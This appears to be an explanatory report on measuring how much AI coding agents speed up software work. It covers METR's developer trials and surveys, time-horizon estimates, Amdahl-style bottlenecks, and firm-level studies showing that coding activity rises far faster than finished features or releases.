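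In the study with maintainers, acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. METR calls this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

The percentage-point gap between test pass rates and acceptance rates can also widen when maintainers accept the same share of passing work. If they always accept half of what passes, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 80% widens the gap from 20 points to 40. The reasons for rejection are more informative. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed and were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved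 mainly on quality. Test scores may therefore rise before acceptance does, which would make the gap widen and then narrow.

There is a sharper disagreement over OpenAI's data. OpenAI wrote in its September report that success had generally risen from January to July across tasks of several lengths. In an essay that month, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam read the trend as flat. OpenAI's November report showed clear gains between March and October. These later figures weaken the case for a flat trend, but they do not show that Naam misread the earlier ones, because the first series stopped in July and OpenAI changed its method before publishing the second.

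The answer also depends on the success rate one cares about. The table applies the same curve as before to both months.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The 80% figures are rough because they rely on only two data points for each month and extrapolate to tasks much shorter than the data cover. But Naam also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI from the fuller data, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google.

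Naam finds that an 80% horizon predicted from benchmarks is 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one. Specialists' speed could explain up to a factor of ten, leaving at least a factor of three for other causes. He thinks the gap is growing quickly. He may be right at 80%, but the evidence is less clear at 50%. METR's longest 50% horizon rose from about 12 hours in February to roughly 40 for the model released in September, a little more than threefold. Given the usual error in METR's estimates, that is not much faster than the 2.6-fold growth on OpenAI's own tasks.

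OpenAI's September report also supports the company's warning about changes in what its researchers delegate. Technical help and monitoring, the tasks on which agents succeed most often, were among the uses that grew notably between January and August. If 30% of an engineer's delegated tasks were monitoring and 70% were code for running models, the average success rate would be 41% at October's rates. If monitoring rose to 60%, the average would rise to 57% without any improvement in the models. Monthly success rates for each kind of task would show how much of the rise came from better agents.

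## Measure how much faster people work with AI

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how much time an agent saves. An engineer whose agent completes half of its tasks may save or lose time, depending on how long she spends briefing it and correcting its mistakes. Researchers often express the time saved as a speed-up, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a task takes two hours without AI and one hour with it, the speed-up is 2. But nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers have to guess at least one of the two times or estimate it from other tasks.

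### The trial that found a slowdown

Most early experiments found that AI made programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that those results apply to ordinary work. In one experiment that found a 56% gain, people built a very basic web server, which probably resembles much of the code models are trained on. Other studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without people working faster if AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

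The METR researchers used real work instead. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks that their project needed and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look better by dividing the work differently. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

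Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

The developers didn't have to use the AI, so if they had judged well when it would help, being allowed to use it should hardly have slowed them down. The slowdown suggests that they often used AI on tasks they could have finished sooner without it. Each had done about eight tasks with AI by the end, but this hardly changed their opinion, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it.

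Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. The explanations included ways AI could waste time directly, faults in the experiment, reasons these developers might be unusually good without AI, and reasons the AI might have done unusually badly. Among the specific factors were the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools (only 44% had used Cursor before). The researchers found evidence that five factors contributed to the slowdown and evidence against six. For the other ten, the evidence was mixed, unclear or absent.

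The researchers could not entirely rule out faults in the experiment. For example, the developers recorded their own times, although most also recorded their screens. But the slowdown persisted when the researchers analysed the data in other ways. The result is good evidence about experts using the tools of early 2025 on code they knew very well. It is much weaker evidence about beginners or unfamiliar projects, and the researchers warned that later models might speed up even the developers in the study.

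### Why the second trial was hard to interpret

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers supplied over 800 tasks from 143 projects, some newer and smaller than those in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The table also converts each change in time into a speed-up, where a figure below 1 means AI slowed people down.

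| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The central estimates suggest an improvement, but both of the later intervals include no effect. METR called the data an unreliable signal and thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to work without AI and others held back tasks. Those developers and tasks were probably the ones with the most to gain. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another said that coding by hand was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

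An invented example shows how this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI saves her six minutes on each of seven tasks and cuts the other three to half an hour each. She leaves those three out of the trial because a coin flip might assign them to be done by hand. A colleague could use AI to finish each of his ten two-hour tasks in half an hour, but he refuses to take part, so the trial includes only the seven tasks on which AI saves six minutes each.

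| Tasks counted | Time by hand | Time with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks | 40 hours | 19.8 hours | about 50% |
| Her ten tasks | 20 hours | 14.8 hours | 26% |
| The seven tasks she submits | 14 hours | 13.3 hours | 5% |

The trial would measure a 5% reduction, although AI could halve the time the two of them need. The coin flip can't correct this, because the missing tasks are left out before it happens. The error also grows as AI improves. If a better model cuts two more of her tasks to half an hour, she will leave those out too, and the trial will still measure 5%. A series of such trials could show no progress while AI improved rapidly.

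METR's actual bias was probably smaller, since most developers and tasks stayed in the study. To estimate it, an independent analyst re-analysed the public data and found that AI reduced working time by 6% across the whole sample, and by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. Assuming that half the sample was missing and resembled these favourable cases, the analyst estimated a reduction of around 20%. But this method can't recover gains larger than any in the data, and someone who expects to save 18 hours out of 20 is the kind of person who would have stayed out of the study.

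The trial had other faults that METR judged less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Many worked on something else while an agent was running, which makes it hard to record how long a task took. If an agent runs for an hour and needs 10 minutes of a developer's attention, she could reasonably report either 10 minutes or 70.

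METR still thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Two imprecise estimates can't show whether the improvement came gradually or all at once in the last weeks of 2025.

### What people say about their own speed

Surveys avoid the refusal problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

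Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was running its first trial. The developers in that trial did different work, so its results don't directly contradict the survey, but they are a reason to distrust it. The developers reported a gain equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast with AI, when they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, the threefold speed-up they reported was really about twofold. METR knows of no other study that compared people's estimates with measured times for the same work, so nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same.

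METR gives several more reasons to doubt the survey's results. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who use AI heavily may have been more willing to answer. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The answers to two questions about value should have roughly matched but didn't. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

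Asking people what they would give up can make them think harder. The median respondent would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question about keeping coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without, which is within METR's range for value. But the implied gain is smaller if the last four people add less than the first six. Both trades were also hypothetical, and METR suggests sometimes actually taking the tools away for a month in future surveys.

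Anthropic's staff have reported the largest gains. When the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users on its staff reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to a post shared by the forum user wunan. METR says fewer than 20 people answered. With so few answers, one very high answer can account for the difference between the median and the mean. If 17 people answer 2x and one answers 20x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3x. A later poll, for Claude Mythos Preview, had 130 respondents.

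By October 2026 the figure in Anthropic's informal polls had reached about 12, six times the rise in the pace of its models' progress. Both figures could be right if limited computing power or slow experiments held the company back. People may also be accurately answering a question that has little to do with how much more they achieve.

### Why a large speed-up can bring a small gain

When AI makes some tasks much quicker, people do more of them, including some they would never have done by hand. So the answer to "How much faster are you?" depends on which tasks the person has in mind. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the value gain, meaning how much more useful work they produce.

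METR's example is an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. AI helps only with the pull requests. The value of her day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so she needs both. In one version, a document takes an hour and a pull request takes five hours without AI, so she produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day. With AI, a pull request also takes an hour, and she produces four of each.

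Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.67. Her new day's work would have taken 24 hours by hand, a speed-up of 3. The value of her day rises from 1.79 to 4, a factor of 2.24. The first two rows of this table use METR's numbers, and the third extends the example.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Speed-up on her old tasks | Value gain | Speed-up on her new tasks |
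|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 23 | 1.92 | 4.8 | 12 |

In the last row, the engineer could truthfully say that AI makes her 12 times as fast, although her work is less than five times as valuable and her old tasks take just over half as long. Between the second row and the third, the speed-up on new tasks quadruples, but the speed-up on old tasks rises by only 15%. She can never do the old tasks more than twice as fast, because the documents still take four hours. A poll about current work can therefore show a large jump when the speed-up on old tasks has almost stopped growing.

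The value gain normally falls between the two speed-ups. It is at least the speed-up on the engineer's old tasks, because she could keep doing those and will change her mix of work only if the new mix is worth more. The speed-up on the new mix overstates her gain, because she would never have chosen that mix when pull requests took five hours each. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this ordering for someone who divides a fixed amount of time to get the most value. It can fail if people misjudge where AI helps, as the developers in the first trial apparently did.

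The researchers call a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than you would expect from the time saved. An interactive dashboard for a researcher's data could be one. Suppose it would take her 16 hours by hand but takes one hour with an agent, and she spends the other seven hours of her day as usual. The whole day's work would have taken 23 hours without AI, so she is nearly three times as fast. If the dashboard is worth only as much as an hour and a half of her normal work, she produces 6% more value than on a normal day.

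METR guesses that Anthropic's staff answer the company's polls with their current tasks in mind, which would inflate the results. This fits METR's own survey, in which people reported a larger gain in speed than in value. Still, a large part of the reported gain could be real. In July, METR (2026) published an argument by its researcher Thomas Kwa that agents have probably made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. He starts from the eightfold rise in the code that the company's engineers merge, and accounts for extra code being worth less when other work doesn't keep up.

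In the simplest version of his model, people keep spending the same share of their time on coding, and

overall gain = (coding speed-up)^(share of time spent coding before AI).

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold speed-up would make them 2.8 times as productive. They would be 2 times as productive if they spent a third of their time coding, and 1.7 times if they spent a quarter. Kwa also tries different assumptions about how easily more code can substitute for other work. The eightfold figure is the weakest part of the estimate. If the true increase in useful code was fourfold and coding took a third of their time, researchers would be 1.6 times as productive.

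Records of how people use AI don't settle how much faster they work, because the records mostly contain tasks people chose to give it. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. But the tasks on their list are broad. A person who asks Claude to draft one memo may write the next five herself, because they depend on conversations that Claude hasn't seen. The fivefold speed-up would then apply to one memo in six, although the calculation applies it to all of them. Using such records to look for an upper bound on the gain is more realistic, and according to METR's *Notas de investigación*, Amy Deng has done this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's own technical staff.

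### Comparing one model with another

Giving everyone the same tasks removes the problem of people choosing tasks that suit AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, proposes estimating how long about 50 tasks would take a person without AI, then timing engineers who do them with the latest coding agent. The post estimates this would cost roughly $10,000 per model if each task takes an hour with AI. The weak point is the estimate of the time without AI. For example, the post estimates 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript code. If it would really take 40 hours, the speed-up on that task is half what the study reports.

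That error cancels out when researchers compare two models on the same task. If people need two hours with the older model and one with the newer, the newer model makes them twice as fast, however long the task would have taken by hand. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run as fast as possible.

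Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so heavy users had much less reason to refuse to take part, and nobody could hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Because the task was fixed, participants also couldn't inflate the result by taking on easy extra work.

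The pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people slower at this task, people using Fable 5 could work 1.8 times as fast as with Opus 4.6 and still be only slightly faster than without AI. If Opus 4.6 had already made them five times as fast, Fable 5 would make them nine times as fast. To find out, METR would need a group that worked without AI. It might be easier to persuade people to do that for one well-paid day than for half of their normal work.

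The figure of 1.8 also depends on how quickly progress slows over the day. Suppose people with an older model make a script run 1.9 times as fast after four hours and 2.0 times as fast after eight, while people with a newer model reach 2.0 after four. By METR's method, the newer model has doubled their speed, although at four hours their script is only about 5% faster than the others'. Jaffe and Sherburn's two measures of research skill differed for the same reason. Someone who pays researchers by the hour may care about the time saved, whereas someone with a fixed deadline will care more about the quality of the script.

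Counting only active human time leaves out the cost of running the models. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If a newer model saves people time by running many more attempts in the background, part of the speed-up comes from the extra spending.

Making a script faster also suits agents, because a computer can time every attempt. The result may not apply to choosing a research question or to changing a large program that other people maintain. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research, and presented it as a test of the method.

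Repeating the method with each new model could help show whether the usefulness of AI rises smoothly. If a third model made people 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 did, it would make them 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6 did. A jump would appear as an unusually large step in the series. The researchers would need several different tasks, because there is a limit to how fast a single script can become, and a series based on one script would level off even if the models kept improving.

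## Trace faster coding through to finished software

A company whose engineers write code faster may not finish software any faster. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it with the rest of the product and release it.

### The bottleneck formula

If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

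1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time needed to produce a new feature, and an agent makes coding five times as fast. Coding then takes 8% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the total speed-up is 1 / 0.68, or 1.47. Even if coding took no time, the total speed-up would be only 1.67. Amdahl's law describes this limit.

A jump in coding ability could therefore be almost invisible in finished software. If the next agent made coding ten times as fast instead of five, the total speed-up would rise from 1.47 to 1.56, a gain of 6%.

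The formula assumes that people can move to whatever work remains. Suppose a company has four engineers who write code and six who do everything else. If coding becomes five times as fast but nobody changes jobs, the other six can't handle more features than before, so the company's output doesn't rise. To reach 1.47 times the original output, about three of the four coders would have to move to design, testing and review.

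The formula can also underestimate the speed-up, because AI helps with review and planning as well as coding. If AI made half of the remaining work twice as fast, the total speed-up would be 1.89, above the formula's limit of 1.67. People also take on different projects once coding takes less time, so the value of their work can rise by more than the speed-up on their old tasks.

However, extra code can slow down the rest of the work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a process in which AI speeds up the average task, but some drafts contain faults that reviewers miss and that later require rework. In the example above, the entire gain would disappear if the other work took 53% longer.

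### What happened at 718 software firms

The most detailed evidence from inside companies covers the path from a line of code to a working feature. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, supplied by Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data include about 300 million events, such as code changes, meetings and entries in Jira, a program teams use to list tasks and mark them finished.

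The firms adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. For example, if code output rose by 35% at the first firm and by 5% at the others, they would attribute the difference of 30 percentage points to the tool.

The main assumption is that, without the tools, early adopters would have followed the same path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because buying such a tool involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, which take much longer at some firms than at others for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they started large projects, because the code from those projects would look like an effect of the agents.

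| Measure | After coding assistants | After coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Completed tasks and features | No significant change | No significant change |

For assistants, which suggest code as a person types or answer questions in a chat, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. All three increases were significant for agents. But the estimates for completed work were small, and for agents they rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long an engineer would need to finish each task, to check whether tasks had become bigger, and found no sign that they had.

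Review became slower. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request. *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* (UA.News) adds that the share of pull requests sent back for changes nearly doubled and the share of employees who review code rose by 14%.

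The delay alone can't explain why completed work didn't clearly rise. It postpones each feature by an extra three and a half days, but once the first ones have come through, the rest follow as fast as engineers submit them. The delay would reduce output over a three-month period by about 4%, and only once. The lasting loss must have another cause. Reviewers may be spending their time on extra rounds of correction, which is Chen and Stratton's explanation, or some of the new code may not belong to any feature the firm had planned.

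Two features of the data make them weaker evidence about today's agents. A firm counts as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tool, which probably understates the effects. The data also end about four months after the release of the models that changed many engineers' habits. By then 95% of the firms had adopted agents, which left few non-adopters for comparison.

### From code to releases

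Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a larger increase in coding, which similarly shrank at later stages of development. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used which tools. Many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

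Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%.

Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate how agents that work on their own affect releases, because those agents can't release software directly. Comparing 140% with 30% is fairer, and the gap is still large.

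Economists call the share of a gain that reaches the final product its pass-through. It depends heavily on which measure of coding one starts from:

| Study | Rise in coding activity | Rise in finished output | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, agents | Lines of code, 30% | Tasks and features, at most 12% | At most 40% |
| Chen and Stratton, agents | Pull requests, 23% | Tasks and features, at most 12% | At most 52% |
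| Demirer and colleagues, agents working alongside a developer | Lines of code, 741% | Releases, 20% | 3% |
| Demirer and colleagues, agents working alongside a developer | Pull requests, 65% | Releases, 20% | 31% |

Most of the apparent loss in the third row occurs between writing lines of code and submitting pull requests, before any review. Some of it may reflect code that is longer than necessary. The drop from pull requests to releases is better evidence of a human bottleneck.

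Demirer and colleagues summarize the bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like wheels and bicycle frames. The estimate for AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage is 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version of their model with equal weights on the two inputs, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

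People also have to want the software. The researchers counted new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four. More new apps fail to find even a modest audience. They may be worse, or users may need longer to discover them, and the researchers can't tell which. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use.

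### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company where conditions strongly favored faster coding. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Across 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, the researchers found that the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

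The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she began to use AI and kept rising as she used it more. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI had raised developers' output by 46% as of April. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

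The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working on more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose much more in newer repositories (44%) than in those from before 2022 (12%, which could be chance).

The study also looked for jumps when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. As a check, the researchers tested an invented release date in August 2025 and found an effect as large as those of the real releases. Even with detailed records from one company, they couldn't separate the effect of a better model from that of people's growing use of AI.

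The company absorbed the extra code mainly by changing its review process. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Reverts, in which developers undo a change, did not become more common. But the revert rate doesn't capture code that works today and is hard to maintain later, and He and colleagues did not measure how much useful software the company released.

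Reviews may have become lighter even without agents. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Developers who worked with agents put as much effort into coding as before, tested slightly more, and wrote 77% longer pull-request descriptions. However, if the comparison group was also using AI that left no trace, some of the apparent general trends would actually be effects of AI.

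Wherever these studies measured finished output, it grew much less than coding activity. The gains differ in size across studies mostly because the samples differ. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had chosen a tool, and found the largest percentage gains among the least active, who started from a low base. Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms, including people who rarely used agents. The study by He and colleagues covered an enthusiastic company and counted pull requests, so its figures leave out any loss between a pull request and a finished feature or release.

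### What Anthropic's merged code implies

An AI developer's finished product is a better AI model, and code is only one input to it. In the simplest version of Thomas Kwa's model, the eightfold rise in merged code makes Anthropic's researchers 2.8 times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding.

An obvious objection is that more code adds little if thinking and experiments haven't sped up. Kwa replies that the amount of code already tells us something about its value. If extra code were nearly worthless, sensible researchers would spend less time producing it. They could then merge eight times as much only if coding had become extraordinarily fast, which would free most of their day for other work. This table applies his formula to different elasticities between code and everything else:

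| Elasticity | Speed-up on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 272 | 1.5% | 2.5 |

The overall gain hardly changes, but the last row is absurd. Kwa rules out elasticities below about 0.5 because he doubts that Anthropic's staff write code 23 times as fast or spend so little time on it. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 concerns different inputs, so it doesn't directly contradict him. But if bottlenecks in AI research are as tight as in their data, most of Anthropic's new code can't be worth as much as the old.

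There are good reasons to think some of the extra code isn't useful. In METR's first trial, developers added an estimated 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for the central estimate reduces the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold and the overall gain to 2.1-fold. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might have very little value. Useful code would then have grown only 2.7-fold, and the overall gain would be 1.6-fold. Researchers may also write more code than is sensible because they enjoy it or because their company publicizes the total.

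Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Kwa argues that the AI's wordiness probably didn't change enough to explain that rise. The argument is reasonable for wordiness but weaker for low-value code, because each better model makes more marginal projects easy enough to try. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, after allowing for AI helping more with routine code.

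Computing power limits how much of this gain reaches the models. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of AI research might depend on researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55, with computing power accounting for the rest. If researchers became 2.8 times as productive, the overall pace would then be about 1.8 times as fast. METR's October assessment implies a similar contribution from AI at Anthropic, but both figures rest on rough guesses and refer to different months.

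### Will more of the gain get through?

People who expect finished software to catch up point out that companies have had little time to adjust. In data from He and colleagues, using AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by an estimated 1.5 after three months and 2 after nine. A study that averages over the first few months will miss much of a gain like that.

Jellyfish, which commented on an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's study, suggests that many firms are cautious and give AI low-risk work such as maintenance. Engineers may also spend the time they save writing tests and cleaning up old code, which can be valuable without producing new features. Both suggestions are plausible, though Jellyfish has an interest in the answer because it sells tools for measuring such things.

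Businesses have adjusted slowly to earlier forms of AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers' use of industrial AI at first reduced productivity and profits, with gains coming later. Older businesses had the largest losses. But factories have to reorganize their machines and stock, so software teams may adapt faster or face different obstacles. In a survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also found that productivity gains came ahead of results, probably because revenue takes time to arrive.

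Automated review could remove some of the delay without any such reorganization. By March 2026, 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had some form of it, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments, so its use could still grow substantially. Early results are mixed. At Jellyfish itself, engineers who used an AI reviewer submitted about twice as many pull requests, but the company reports that their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 for other engineers. It thinks the extra pull requests were competing for the same human reviewers.

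Those who emphasize bottlenecks expect coding activity to keep growing much faster than releases until AI can do more of the work that follows coding. Demirer and colleagues say this depends on whether models learn to write code that needs less review or take over later stages themselves. Those who emphasize slow adjustment expect completed features to rise over the next year or two even if the models stay the same, starting with the firms that adopted agents first. Extending Chen and Stratton's data would test the second prediction. If, after 18 months with agents, the earliest adopters complete no more features than before while their code keeps growing, slow adjustment will be much less convincing.

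Even if the bottleneck is real, it may not loosen gradually. Suppose AI makes every kind of work it takes on five times as fast, and it steadily takes on more kinds:

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 2.8 |
| 100% | 5.0 |

Automating the first 40% of the work speeds up software production less than automating the last 20%. Production of finished software could therefore lag behind coding for years and then speed up sharply, even if AI took over the remaining steps at a constant rate.
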